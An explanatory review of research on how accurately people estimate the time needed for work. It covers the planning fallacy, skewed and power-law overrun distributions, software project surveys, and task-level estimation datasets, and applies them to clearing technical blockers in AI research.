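# How well researchers predict the time needed to clear technical blockers

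## Predicting research time: terms, measures and the planning fallacy

Time prediction means estimating how long a piece of work will take. Psychologists have studied it since the 1970s, mostly with students and everyday tasks, and software engineers study it separately as effort estimation. In artificial intelligence (AI), people use these predictions to plan research, to forecast when AI systems will reach a given ability, and to judge whether safety research will be ready in time. Much of the work being predicted consists of clearing technical blockers, which are specific unsolved problems that a project or field must overcome before it can reach its next step.

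Suppose a team is training a large language model. After nine days the loss, a measure of the model's errors that should keep falling, shoots up and stays up. Engineers call this divergence. The cause might be a corrupt batch of data, a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) set too high, rounding errors in the arithmetic or a faulty chip. The team can test each possible cause in about a day by rerunning from a saved copy of the model with one thing changed. The team's manager wants a date for the fix, but nobody can say how many tests it will take or whether the true cause is one of these four.

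### What an estimate refers to

An engineer's estimate of "two weeks" could refer to effort or calendar time. Effort is the hours spent working, and calendar time is the days between start and finish. Thirty hours of debugging can take three weeks if the engineers have to queue for computers. Effort and calendar time can differ widely even for short tasks. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) reports an experiment in which students took between six and seven days on average to finish a computer tutorial that needed about one hour of work.

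"Two weeks" could also be a most likely figure, a median, a mean or a promise. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen (2018) illustrate the differences in *Time Predictions* with an invented record of 1,000 drives to work. The most common driving time is 30 minutes, but only about 30% of the drives take 30 minutes or less. The median is 37 minutes, and the mean is 40 because a few drives take much longer than the rest. A driver who wants to keep a promised arrival time nine times in ten has to allow 55 minutes.

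People who give estimates rarely say what they mean by them, and some don't know. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe a study in which software developers estimated the same programming task and then explained what their estimates meant. Of the developers, 37% had assumed that nothing unexpected would go wrong. Another 27% meant the most likely outcome, 5% meant something like a median, 9% meant a figure they were very unlikely to exceed, and 22% could not say.

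Measured accuracy depends on what the estimate was meant to represent. Grimstad, Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold (2005), in *Software effort estimation terminology*, collected estimates from a Norwegian software company, where they had asked for the most likely effort but often received something else. Projects that did give the most likely effort overran by 11% on average. Projects whose estimates included a safety margin used 8% less effort than estimated, but once the researchers removed the margins, these projects had also overrun, by about 10%. The two groups were therefore about equally good at estimating. Changes to the work can also distort the measurement. One project in the same company appeared to overrun its estimate by 50%, but 40 percentage points of that came from features added along the way. Of the 31 textbooks and research papers that Grimstad and colleagues reviewed, only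 three made clear what they meant by an estimate.

### Measures of error

An invented example introduces the measures. For each of five blockers, a team estimates 10 days and says it is 80% sure of finishing in 5 to 15 days. It clears four, in 5, 8, 13 and 24 days. The fifth is still open after 30 days, when the team stops keeping records.

The *overrun ratio* is actual time divided by estimated time. For the blocker that took 13 days it is 1.3, or 30% over the estimate. The four finished blockers have ratios of 0.5, 0.8, 1.3 and 2.4. The fifth is a *censored case* because observation stopped before the work was finished, so the team knows only that its ratio is at least 3. Leaving out such cases makes the record look better than it was. Without the fifth blocker, the median ratio is 1.05, which looks almost perfect. Including it raises the median to 1.3, however long it eventually takes,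 because its ratio will be the highest of the five. The mean can't be calculated because the fifth ratio isn't known exactly.

*Bias* is the typical direction and size of the errors. Here, estimates were about 30% too short. *Scatter* is how widely the errors spread around the bias. Here, actual times ranged from half the estimate to more than three times the estimate. A forecaster can have one without the other. If one project finishes 10% under its estimate and another 10% over, the bias is zero, but the average size of the errors is still 10%.

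The team's range of 5 to 15 days is a *prediction interval*, a range given with a stated confidence. The *hit rate* is the share of such ranges that contain the actual result. Three of the five blockers fell inside the range, so the hit rate was 60%, compared with a stated confidence of 80%. The gap can be much larger in real predictions. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen report a study in which students gave 98% prediction intervals for software tasks, and only 57% of the intervals contained the actual time.

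### Why fair estimates add up to a late plan

Task durations are skewed to the right, meaning that most cluster at the short end and a few are much longer. No task can take less than zero time, but there is no limit to how long it can take. The T-REX infrastructure project in Denver, a great success in construction, finished 22 months early on a schedule of about seven years. By contrast, builders began the Sagrada Família in Barcelona in the early 1880s and had completed 15% of it by 1926. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, who give both examples, add that a delay leaves more time for other things to go wrong. The church was so late that it was still under construction when a civil war broke out. A project that goes quickly gets no matching benefit, because it has less and less time left to save.

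The lognormal distribution is a common way to describe such durations. It assumes that the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve (the normal distribution), so a task is as likely to take more than twice the median time as less than half of it. The distribution has two parameters, the median m and σ (sigma), which measures the spread of the logarithm. The most likely time is m·e^(−σ²) and the mean is m·e^(σ²/2), so the gap between them widens as σ grows.

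Suppose a plan has ten tasks, done one after another, each with a median of one week and a σ of 1. A planner who allows one week for each task isn't being optimistic, since every task is as likely to finish early as late. The ten medians add up to 10 weeks, but the mean of each task is e^0.5, or 1.65 weeks, so the expected total is about 16.5 weeks. If the tasks are independent, the plan overruns its 10 weeks more than four times in five. Using the most likely time for each task would be far worse, because that is e^(−1), or 0.37 weeks, and ten of them make a plan of less than four weeks.

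Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen also describe a similar case, an information technology project of 443 tasks. More tasks finished under their estimates (215) than over them (196), but the project still took 3,130 hours against a predicted 2,723, an overrun of 15%, because a task can exceed its estimate by far more than it can fall below it.

Experience in estimating doesn't seem to protect against the mistake. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen (2022), in *When 2 + 2 should be 5*, found that professionals gave totals that did not fit their own estimates for the parts, and attributed such inconsistencies largely to simple adding of the estimates. Adding can also make a plan too long. Each task in the ten-task example has a one in ten chance of lasting more than 3.6 weeks. A cautious planner who adds up ten of these limits gets 36 weeks, but a plan of about 25 weeks would have the same one in ten chance of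 overrunning.

### The planning fallacy

Skew would make plans late even if people judged every task without bias. Kahneman and Tversky (1977) argued in *Intuitive Prediction* that people also misjudge individual tasks. They coined the term "planning fallacy" for people's tendency to expect their own task to go faster than similar tasks have gone, even when they know how long those tasks took. Their examples included scientists and writers, as well as engineers predicting how long power station repairs would take.

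Their explanation depends on the difference between singular information, which concerns the case at hand, and distributional information, which concerns how similar cases turned out. They called planning from singular information an internal approach and planning from distributional information an external approach. Later writers mostly call these the inside view and the outside view. For the diverged training run, a planner taking the inside view would list the suspected causes and allow a day to test each, while one taking the outside view would ask how long the last dozen diverged runs held the team up.

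The inside view tends to underestimate time because a plan stays on schedule only if no disruption delays it, and people are bad at adding up many small risks. If ten independent problems each have a 10% chance of delaying a building, the chance that at least one does is 65%. Kahneman and Tversky thought that adding a margin for slippage rarely corrected this, since the adjusted estimate stays too close to the original. They also thought the outside view was limited for nearly unique questions, such as when medicine will have an effective cure for leukaemia, because hardly any record exists for these. Many research blockers also have few precedents, which makes it hard to use reference class forecasting, the formal procedure that grew out of the outside view.

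Buehler and colleagues found few existing measurements of the planning fallacy and ran five studies. For the first, they telephoned 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo who were in the last semester of an honours thesis. The students predicted, as accurately as they could, when they would submit the finished thesis. They also predicted the date if everything went as well as it possibly could, and the date if everything went as poorly as it possibly could. The course coordinator recorded the day each thesis arrived.

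| Forecast | Predicted days (mean) | Actual days (mean) | Finished by that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything goes as well as possible | 27.4 | 55.5 | 10.8% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 | 55.5 | 29.7% |
| Everything goes as poorly as possible | 48.6 | 55.5 | 48.7% |

The mean actual time was 1.6 times the mean of the students' best estimates. This ratio understates the delay, because four students had still not finished two semesters after the survey, and these censored cases are included in the percentages but not in the averages. The forecasts were still informative, since students who predicted a later date tended to finish later, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual days.

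Skew could explain the 29.7% without any bias, since the invented commuter who quotes the most likely driving time is also on time in only 30% of cases. The worst-case forecasts are much harder to explain this way, because fewer than half the students met a date that assumed everything would go badly. The second study also suggests bias. Students said they were 74% certain on average of finishing an academic project by the date they gave, but only 37% of the projects were done by then. Some of these students knew that the researchers would check their accuracy, and their forecasts were just as optimistic as the others'.

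### Competing explanations

The explanation for the planning fallacy with the most direct evidence is that people focus on their plan for the task and ignore their past experience. In their third study, Buehler and colleagues had students think aloud while predicting when they would finish a school assignment. Plans for the work made up 71% of the thoughts, past experience 7% and possible obstacles 3%. When students recalled an earlier failure to finish on time, they tended to attribute it to something temporary and specific to that occasion, more so than when they explained a friend's lateness. People who reason this way can remember missed deadlines without learning from them.

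The fourth study tested the idea in an experiment with the one-hour computer tutorial. Students in a control group finished an average of 1.3 days later than they predicted. Recalling past assignments before predicting hardly helped. Another group worked out when they would finish if they kept to their usual habits and described how that might happen. Their average bias fell to 0.1 days, but the average size of their errors, ignoring direction, was 1.9 days, compared with 1.8 in the control group. The exercise had made some students too pessimistic, and their errors offset those of students who were still too optimistic.

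Roy and Christenfeld (2007), in *Bias in memory predicts bias in estimation of future task duration*, attribute underestimation partly to memory. People also underestimate how long past tasks took, so someone who relies on memory will still predict too short a time. In their experiments, the tendency to underestimate disappeared when the task was new.

Incentives also affect how optimistic predictions are. *An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy* proposes that people are optimistic because the pleasure of expecting an easy task outweighs the average harm from planning badly. The model implies that paying people for accurate predictions should reduce the bias and paying them for speed should increase it, and existing experiments fit both implications. Optimism also affects which work gets started, since people are more likely to take on a job they believe will be quick.

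Unforeseen steps are another possible explanation for the bias. Technical blockers are new almost by definition, so estimates for them should be fairly unbiased if faulty memory drives the bias, but among the most biased if unforeseen steps drive it.

### How general the bias is, and which way it runs

Researchers disagree about how far the planning fallacy extends. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen reviewed studies of time prediction across many kinds of work and found no overall tendency to underestimate. The average error was about 20–30%, in either direction. People showed little bias on laboratory tasks and small programming jobs, and overestimated some of them, but they tended to underestimate larger software projects. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen attribute the difference partly to the laboratory setting, where tasks are short and hold few surprises. The lack of bias there is therefore weak evidence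 about research projects that last months.

Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Buehler's students predicted a date, and a date can slip because of other commitments even if the work takes exactly the hours expected. *Backward planning*, a study of how the direction of planning affects such predictions, cautions that the well-documented optimism about completion times doesn't automatically extend to other predictions of time. A study of overruns in calendar days is therefore only indirect evidence about overruns in hours of effort, and vice versa.

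People tend to finish their own projects later than they predict, but AI has recently passed many milestones earlier than forecasters expected. One possible reason for the difference is that AI forecasters usually predict other people's work. In Buehler and colleagues' fifth study, observers predicted that students from the tutorial experiment would take 8.5 days to finish. The students had predicted 5.5 days and took 6.8. The observers paid more attention to the students' past performance than the students had, and the students happened to finish earlier than their own accounts of past assignments suggested. The researchers expected that observers would also have predicted too little time if the students had been slower than usual. Similarly, people who forecast AI from its past pace would predict milestones too late if that pace picks up.

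Another possible reason is the skew. A project with ten tasks in a row isn't done until all of them are finished, but a field reaches a milestone as soon as one team does. If ten independent teams attempt the same task, again with a median of one week and a σ of 1, half the time the fastest team finishes within about a day and a half. A forecaster who thinks about a typical team will then expect the result too late. If this explanation is right, laboratories' own projects should still run past their planned dates, even while the field reaches milestones earlier than forecast.

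## Software projects and their overruns

Software projects provide a detailed record of late and over-budget work. They last months or years, and companies usually estimate them in advance and track the cost, so researchers have compared estimates with results since the 1980s. Some studies measured hours of effort, while others measured cost (mostly developers' pay) or calendar time.

### How often projects overrun, and by how much

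Moløkken and Jørgensen, in *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation*, compared ten surveys published between 1984 and 2002. They concluded that 60–80% of projects exceed their estimated effort or schedule, and that the average overrun in effort or cost is 30–40%. For the oldest survey, researchers interviewed managers at 23 large organisations in the United States about 72 projects, which lasted ten and a half months on average. Of these, 61% went over budget and 10% came in under it. The median cost overrun was 34%. Slightly more projects finished late (65%), but the typical delay was smaller, at 22%.

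None of the surveys used a random sample. Reported response rates ranged from about 23% to 51%, and managers may have preferred to understate their own overruns. The figure of 30–40% is therefore rough, although three separate surveys in the United States and Canada all gave 33% or 34%.

A much higher and better-known figure comes from the 1994 "Chaos report" by the Standish Group, an American consultancy. People cite it for an average cost overrun of either 89% or 189%. Jørgensen and Moløkken, in *How Large Are Software Cost Overruns?*, traced the confusion to Standish itself. In some places Standish wrote that projects overran their estimates by 189%, and in another that they cost 189% of their estimates, which is an overrun of 89%. It sometimes applied the figure only to "challenged" projects (those late, over budget or missing features) and sometimes included cancelled projects. Jørgensen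 and Moløkken recalculated the average from Standish's breakdown and got about 89%, so the larger number may be a mistake. Half of the 50 web documents they checked repeated the 189% figure.

Even 89% is more than twice what the other surveys found. Standish left successful projects out of the average, but these made up only 16% of its sample, too few to explain the gap. The choice of projects probably matters more, because Standish wrote that it had asked IT executives to "share failure stories". Its questionnaire also seems to have had no option for projects that cost less than estimated, so a manager whose project saved money may have had to tick "less than 20% overrun". Jørgensen and Moløkken asked how Standish had selected its projects, and Standish replied that telling them would be like giving its business away.

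Standish's figure for the average overrun fell from 189% to 142% in 1996, 69% in 1998 and 43% in 2002. Jørgensen and Moløkken doubt that companies improved so quickly and suspect that the later samples contained fewer failures. The first drop also worried Standish's founder, Jim Johnson. According to InfoQ, a software news site, the company held back its 1996 survey while it looked for the cause, and Johnson pointed to changes in software development in the mid-1990s. Meanwhile, one report used the disputed 189% figure as the industry average and described a project's 146% overrun as not that bad by comparison.

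### Little sign of improvement

If Standish's apparent improvement came from better sampling, the rest of the record is nearly flat. Jørgensen (2014), in *What We Do and Don't Know about Software Development Effort Estimation*, put the average overrun at about 30% and concluded that accuracy had hardly changed since the 1980s. A Norwegian survey from 2003 fits this. Moløkken-Østvold (2004), in *Effort and Schedule Estimation of Software Development Projects*, reported that 76% of its projects had used more effort than estimated, with an average overrun of 41%, and that 62% had finished late, with an average schedule overrun of 25%. (This is the Moløkken of the earlier review, under a longer surname.)

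*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) uses the largest data set, with records of 5,392 projects that ended between 2002 and 2014, and also finds no significant trend in cost overruns. It cites a US Department of Defense figure that only 35% of the department's IT projects were within budget in the 2020 fiscal year. The other 65% were over budget, a share similar to those in the surveys of the 1980s.

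Accounting Today's *A third of enterprise software projects hit time, cost overruns* reports better results from a more recent poll of 131 respondents, conducted between August 2022 and December 2023. Their organisations were mostly mid-sized businesses that license software, so the results may not apply well to projects that build something new. None of these figures measure how accurate estimates are when AI agents write most of the code.

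### Expert judgement against formal models

Estimation methods have changed as little as the results. Most companies still rely on expert judgement, in which an experienced person settles on a number partly by intuition. The main alternative is a formal model, often of this kind:

effort = a × size^b × adjustment factor

Size might be the expected number of lines of code. The adjustment factor reflects things like the complexity of the work and the team's skill, and a and b come from data on past projects.

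In many fields, such as medical diagnosis, simple statistical models predict at least as well as experts. Software seems to be an exception, though the experts' lead is small. *Forecasting of Software Development Work Effort* (Jørgensen, 2007) found sixteen studies that compared the two, and experts were more accurate on average in ten of them. The six field studies split evenly and showed no large differences. Jørgensen's earlier *A Review of Studies on Expert Estimation of Software Development Effort* covered fifteen studies. Experts did better in five, models did better in five, and five were inconclusive.

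Accuracy can depend far more on which expert or model is used than on whether an expert or a model is used. In one experiment from the 2007 review, five experienced professionals estimated ten finished projects from a list of 37 attributes. The best of them compared each project with similar ones from memory and was wrong by 32% on average. The worst, whose background was in military software, was wrong by 1,107%. The two models in the experiment had average errors of 107% and 758%.

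Models were more accurate when they had been fitted to the organisation's own past projects. Experts beat models with little or no such fitting in four studies and lost in one, but they beat closely fitted models in only two studies and lost in four. The remaining results were mixed. Experts did better when they had information the model lacked, for instance that one of the developers had just solved a similar problem. Their average error was 36% in studies where they had such information and 157% where they had only the model's inputs, although the projects in the second group may also have been harder to estimate. Jørgensen thinks models are most useful where people are strongly inclined to optimism, as they may be on large projects. Estimates that combined expert judgement with a model were about as accurate as the better of the two.

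Models have an advantage over expert judgement when a team has records of similar problems from its own organisation, and when those problems' features have a stable relationship to the time they took. A team facing a new research problem would struggle to meet these conditions and would have to rely on expert judgement. But the most accurate expert in the experiment also relied on similar past cases.

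### Ranges that are too narrow

An estimator who can't predict the exact effort might still know how uncertain the estimate is. Jørgensen, Teigen and Moløkken tested this in *Better Sure than Safe?* using the minimum and maximum figures that developers attach to their estimates. They looked through more than 100 projects at six organisations, but only three had recorded results in a form that allowed a comparison, so most of the developers had no way of learning whether their ranges were accurate.

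In those three projects, the developers gave ranges for 49 activities, meant to be wide enough that the actual effort was very unlikely to fall outside them. The ranges contained the actual effort for 21%, 33% and 44% of the activities in the respective projects. The projects' total effort was still within 15% of the estimates, because errors on separate activities largely cancelled out. In one project the average range was about a third as wide as the estimate, and it would have had to be about three times as wide as the estimate to contain nine results in ten. Students did somewhat better across 13 projects, where their 90% confidence ranges contained the result 62% of the time.

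The researchers also had 20 professionals estimate a project that another team in their company had already finished in about 2,400 hours. The professionals' best estimates ran from 220 to 2,286 hours, and only two of their twenty 90% ranges included the true figure. This is weaker evidence than estimates of 20 different projects would be, because bad luck on a single project would make all the estimates wrong together. The project's leader, however, said that it had met no exceptional problems.

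People may pay little attention to the confidence level they are asked for when they give a range. A 99% range should be several times as wide as a 50% range, but when Jørgensen and colleagues asked four groups of students for ranges, each at a different confidence level (50%, 75%, 90% or 99%), the typical width was almost the same in every group.

Managers also reward narrow ranges. In another test, 37 professionals compared two imaginary developers who gave the same best estimates and claimed the same 90% confidence. One developer's narrow ranges contained three of five results, while the other's wide ranges contained four. Thirty-five of the professionals preferred the developer with the narrow ranges, and most thought this developer knew more about how to do the work. Developers who want to look competent therefore have a reason to hide uncertainty. Later work tried to avoid this problem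 by building the ranges from an organisation's past errors.

### Extreme overruns

The ranges fail most badly for projects that go far over their estimates. Flyvbjerg and colleagues had estimated and actual costs for 4,677 projects. The median ratio of actual to estimated cost was 1.0, but the mean was 1.8. The highest ratio was about 280, for a workflow customisation that was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000.

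A median of 1.0 is hard to reconcile with surveys in which most projects overran. Part of the reason may be that the estimates came from the final business case, after internal negotiation, and could include a contingency (a reserve for unexpected costs) of up to 15%. Safety margins also hid a typical overrun of about 10% at the Norwegian company that Grimstad and colleagues studied. The sample probably makes the industry look better than it is, too, because only 29 of the 367 firms that the researchers approached agreed to share data, and cancelled projects are missing.

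The researchers argue that large overruns follow a *power law*, a distribution in which extreme values become rare only slowly. Above a threshold x₀, the share of projects with a ratio greater than x is

(x / x₀)^−(α − 1)

where a smaller α (alpha) means a fatter tail. For costs, they estimated an α of 2.3 above a threshold of 2. Of the projects that cost more than twice their estimate, then, 2^−1.3 or 41% go on to cost more than four times as much. Of those, 41% go on to pass eight times, and the chance of doubling again never falls. In a lognormal distribution it does fall. With a median of 1 and a σ of 1, the chance of going from two to four times the estimate is 34%, from four to eight 23%, and from eight to sixteen 15%. The power law fitted the cost overruns significantly better than a lognormal did.

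Such a tail makes an average unreliable. When α is between 2 and 3, the distribution has a finite mean but an infinite variance, so one extreme case can sharply raise a sample's average. One project with a ratio of 280 would have added almost 4 to the average ratio in the 1984 survey of 72 projects. The worst overrun also tends to grow with the size of the sample. With an α of 2.3, it should be about six times as large in a sample of ten times as many projects.

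If α is below 2, even the mean is infinite. Flyvbjerg and colleagues got values below 2 when they fitted only the part of the tail above thresholds between about 7 and 19, and they concluded that the average cost overrun doesn't exist. That conclusion goes further than the data can support, because it relies on relatively few projects and assumes the curve continues without limit, whereas real clients run out of money or cancel.

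A contingency reserve of 15% covers small overruns but is almost irrelevant to large ones. Among projects that have already passed twice their estimate, a budget of about 12 times the estimate would cover nine in ten, and about 69 times would cover 99 in 100. No organisation would set that much aside for each project, so organisations have to limit the damage in some other way, such as deciding in advance when to stop.

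Overruns in calendar time have a thinner tail than overruns in effort. The researchers fitted the same kind of curve to schedule data for 962 projects and effort data for 158. The last column below is calculated from α.

| Overrun in | Projects | Threshold ratio | α | Chance that a ratio above the threshold doubles again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 4,677 | 2.00 | 2.3 | 41% |
| Effort | 158 | 1.49 | 2.6 | 33% |
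| Schedule | 962 | 1.08 | 3.3 | 20% |

With an α above 3, the schedule overruns have a finite mean and variance. This is plausible because a tiny job can cost 280 times its budget, but people would almost always abandon a one-year project long before it had taken 280 years. A lognormal distribution may still describe durations well enough. Flyvbjerg and colleagues cite an earlier study by Little of 106 projects at one company. On average, the projects took about twice as long as estimated, and their overruns followed a lognormal distribution.

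Dependencies between the parts of a system might explain the extreme cases. Flyvbjerg and colleagues simulated projects with 300 components, of which about half had no links and one had links to 75 others. In each run, a random component exceeded its planned cost by a random amount. The same overrun then spread to every component linked to it, and from those to further components. After 5,000 runs, the simulated overruns had a power-law tail with an α of 2.5, so dependencies can produce such a tail. But the researchers chose the extreme numbers of links themselves and let a single component overrun by up to 280 times its planned cost, so the simulation is weak evidence that real overruns arise this way.

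Extreme cost overruns seem to be worse in IT than elsewhere. In *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2025) compared IT with 22 other types of project and found that its cost risk was uniquely high. Percival, in *When IT Projects Go Wild*, gives the sample as 11,011 projects, including roads, wind farms and nuclear power. Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that IT's risk may be higher because decisions are hasty and each system is largely made to order. Research is also made to order, but these studies did not measure it.

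### Causes of the overruns

Managers usually name two causes of overruns. In one survey that Moløkken and Jørgensen reviewed, 51% blamed cost overruns on optimistic estimates and 50% on changes to the design or implementation. In another, managers rated users' frequent requests for changes highest among the causes. Managers have an interest in blaming the customer, so we can't tell from their answers how much each cause contributes.

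Changing scope accounts for some overruns. In the project from the previous section, added features caused 40 of the 50 percentage points. Whether this should count as an overrun is partly a matter of definition. *How Common Is Cost Overrun and Cost Growth?* counts it because the final cost still exceeds the approved budget. That makes sense for a client who wants to know how much money to set aside, but it is misleading for judging an estimator's skill, since nobody estimated the features that came later. Scope can also shrink, and a team that quietly drops features may finish on time. None of the surveys asked users what they had received.

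Competitive bidding can produce overruns even when every bidder is unbiased, an effect economists call the winner's curse. Suppose five companies bid for a project, and each is as likely to estimate too high as too low. Their errors follow a lognormal distribution with a σ of 0.3, so about two-thirds of the bids fall between 26% below the true effort and 35% above it. If the client always takes the lowest bid, the winner will typically have underestimated the effort by about 29%, and the project will overrun by about 40%. In this invented example, unbiased estimates produce an overrun as large as those in the surveys.

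Real data suggest that bidding explains much of the bias, though probably not all of it. According to Jørgensen, in-house projects show no general tendency towards underestimation and may even tend towards overestimation. In one survey listed by Flyvbjerg and colleagues, 89 in-house projects had an average cost overrun of 10%, but the results varied so much that this average is barely distinguishable from zero. The same projects used 16% more effort than planned and overran their schedules by 23%. By comparison, 155 projects at an Indian contractor had an average cost overrun of 25%. In the Norwegian survey, projects for public clients overran by 67% on average and those for private clients by 21%. Moløkken-Østvold attributes this difference to politics, organisation and staff.

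A client can also distort an estimate before any bid goes in. Estimators who know what a client hopes to pay tend to give a figure too close to it, usually without noticing, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Jørgensen considers it perhaps the strongest way to mislead an estimator and writes that no reliable cure exists. Even describing a project as "small and simple" when asking what it will cost can lower the estimate. Formal models offer only partial protection, because people still have to judge the inputs. Anchoring can raise or lower an estimate, so it leads to overruns only where the anchors are usually low. In research, a conference deadline or the end of a grant could act as a low anchor.

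Deliberate understatement is the hardest cause to test, because a dishonestly low estimate looks the same in the records as an optimistic one. Moløkken and Jørgensen write from experience that many projects begin with a realistic estimate, but managers find it unacceptable and press the estimators to lower it. People may then record the lowered estimate as over-optimistic.

The experiment with 20 professionals helps to separate these explanations. They had no contract to win and no obvious reason to mislead, and nobody had told them the budget or the company's original estimate of 1,240 hours. All 20 still estimated less than the 2,400 hours the project actually took, and their average was 1,088. At least on this project, people underestimated without anchoring or competitive bidding. Developers and project managers, who knew the most about the technical work, gave the lowest estimates. Jørgensen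 and colleagues suggest that they broke the project into detailed steps and left some out, while the sales-oriented managers thought about whole projects. This is the inside view that Kahneman and Tversky described, and it should affect researchers who plan around a technical problem in the same way.

### Estimates that change the work

People work to their estimates, but all these comparisons treat the actual effort as if the estimate had no influence on it. A team with too much time may use all of it, an effect known as Parkinson's law, and a team with too little may cut corners. Jørgensen warns of both, and adds that low estimates can lead to rework later. In the short run both effects bring the actual effort closer to the estimate, so the records probably make estimators look more accurate than they are. The same effects might also help explain why so many of Flyvbjerg's projects cost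 almost exactly what their planners expected.

The objection applies most strongly to the comparison of experts with models. In some field studies, the developers worked to the expert's estimate, while the researchers calculated the model's estimate after the work was done. The experts may have been more accurate partly because developers tried to meet their estimates. Jørgensen notes this weakness in two studies, but the researchers in one of them, which covered 145 maintenance tasks, concluded that the estimates had not affected the effort. Experiments with finished projects avoid the problem, because an estimate cannot change work that is already done. In four such experiments, experts were still more accurate than models not fitted to the organisation.

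Technical blockers leave less room for this kind of adjustment. A team can finish a software project on time by dropping a feature, but a training run isn't fixed if it still diverges. Work can still expand to fill an estimate that was too long, which hides the error, while an estimate that was too short will show as a delay. Records of blockers could therefore look worse than records of whole projects even if the estimators were equally good.

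## Estimates for single programming tasks

A technical blocker is usually closer in size to a single task than to a whole project. Most programming tasks take hours or days, and a few companies have recorded both the estimated and actual times for thousands of them. Derek Jones, a software engineer who collects these records, has analysed several of the largest sets with people who knew how the work was done.

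### Ten thousand tasks at one company

Software in Partnership (SiP) was a British company that wrote insurance software. Jones and Cullum (2019), in *A conversation around the analysis of the SiP effort estimation dataset*, studied 10,266 tasks that its 22 developers estimated between 2004 and 2014. Cullum had started and run the company. About 86% of the tasks involved a single developer, who also made the estimate. Once a client approved an estimate, SiP's software locked it, and developers entered their actual hours at the end of each day.

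The simplest relation that fitted the data was

actual hours = 1.1 × (estimated hours)^0.87

The formula explains just over 70% of the variance in the logarithm of the actual times. Because its exponent is below 1, tasks with estimates ten times as long took only about 7.4 times as long. The formula predicts that tasks estimated at about two hours will take as long as estimated. Tasks with shorter estimates tended to run over, and those with longer estimates tended to finish early. Tasks estimated at one hour took 1.36 hours on average, and those estimated at 100 hours took only 63 hours.

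This pattern could arise even if developers aren't especially cautious about long tasks. Every estimate contains some random error, so the longest estimates include many that are too long by chance. The pattern reverses if we start from the actual times. The SiP figures imply that a task that took ten times as long as another had an estimate only about six times as long, so the tasks that took longest were mostly underestimated. Someone who looks back at the blockers that delayed a project is looking at these tasks, and will see more underestimation than a planner who checks every estimate.

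In Jones's fit, the median actual time for SiP tasks equalled the estimate at every task size. Cullum says that only about 30% of the estimates were too low. Individual estimates were much less reliable, though. According to the fitted quartiles, a quarter of the tasks estimated at 10 hours took less than about 5.5 hours, and another quarter took more than about 14.

Some of this accuracy may come from the way developers kept their records. They had to account for seven hours every day and rarely used a timer, so it would have been easy to enter the estimate as the actual time. Other records make the estimates look less accurate than they were. One developer never closed a 14-hour task and kept adding hours to it until it appeared to have taken 113.

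*The CESAW dataset* (Jones and Nichols, 2021) covers 61,817 tasks from 45 projects. The timekeeping was better because developers timed themselves with an electronic stopwatch. The exponent was almost the same, at 0.85, but the estimates explained only 52% of the variance.

The size of the errors is similar in most collections of this kind. According to Shape of Code's *What is known about software effort estimation in 2024* (2024), a summary on Jones's blog, about 30% of estimates are accurate, 68% are within a factor of two of the actual time and 95% within a factor of four. A lognormal distribution with a median ratio of 1 and a σ of 0.69 would give almost exactly the last two figures.

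### Round numbers and experience

Six values make up 54% of the developers' estimates at SiP. Estimates cluster at 7, 14, 21 and 28 hours because the company's working day was seven hours long, and more than 300 are for 35 hours, a full week. Hardly anyone estimated six hours. Jones suggests that clients find round numbers more believable, and Cullum agrees that the developers had adapted to the way their clients thought. However, rounding explains little of the error. Rounding six hours to five or seven changes an estimate by about 17%, while almost a third of estimates are off by more than a factor of two.

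Jones expected estimates to improve with practice but found no sign of it. When he added experience to the model, the results implied that some developers increasingly overestimated while others increasingly underestimated. Cullum thinks that accuracy did improve during the years of heavy development, and that developers later preferred to overestimate because clients minded delays more. Developers may also have become faster and lowered their estimates to match, which would leave their accuracy unchanged.

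Personal bias was more persistent, with some people consistently estimating too low and others too high. Two of the most consistent underestimators worked in sales and client management, and nobody reviewed their estimates at the weekly meetings where developers had to explain their misses. Cullum thinks this is why they never improved, but the evidence that feedback works is weak because it comes from only two people, whose jobs differed from everyone else's.

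### Conditions that go with poor estimates

Jørgensen, in *Regression Models of Software Development Effort Estimation Accuracy and Bias*, tried to find out which estimates go wrong. Over about ten months, staff at a Norwegian web development company filled in a questionnaire before and after each task they expected to take more than a day. The 49 tasks had an average estimate of 89 hours and took an average of 117.

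Errors in either direction were larger when a developer rather than a project leader made the estimate, when the estimator didn't take part in the work, and when the customer cared more about delivery time than about cost or quality. Each condition added about 13 percentage points to a baseline error of 14% of the actual time.

Project leaders made smaller errors, but they were more likely to underestimate. The table gives the average bias in Jørgensen's model as a share of the actual time.

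| Estimator | Rated own past estimates as within 20% | Rated own past estimates as worse than that |
|---|---|---|
| Project leader | 12% too low | 39% too low |
| Developer | 17% too high | 10% too low |

The leaders said that a slightly low estimate pushes people to work efficiently, so their figures were partly targets. More surprisingly, people who knew that their earlier estimates had been poor tended to underestimate more than their colleagues did, even though they could have allowed more time. This resembles the planning fallacy.

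These results are suggestive at best, because they come from only 49 tasks. The model of error size explained 11% of the variance, and the model of bias explained 21%. Jørgensen also tested whether the first set of conditions could predict which estimates would be off by 30% or more. The predictions were right for 63% of the tasks, but someone who always guessed "less than 30%" would have been right for 61%.

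Estimators often attribute an accurate estimate to having done a similar task before, and an inaccurate one to changes in the requirements. One developer spent 186 hours on a task estimated at 70 because there was nothing else to start on, and used the time to polish the work and add features. If familiarity makes estimates accurate, estimates for new research problems should be less accurate, but not necessarily too low. Cullum says that SiP's larger estimates were usually for functionality the company had never built before, and these were too high on average, perhaps because the developers added a margin of 5–20%.

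### How reasonable estimates add up to a late project

Jørgensen's list of tasks also shows how an estimated total can be too low when most of the individual estimates are reasonable. The median task took 1.11 times its estimate, but the 49 tasks together took 5,742 hours against an estimated 4,347, or 1.32 times as long. One task, estimated at 300 hours, took 998 and accounts for half of the extra time.

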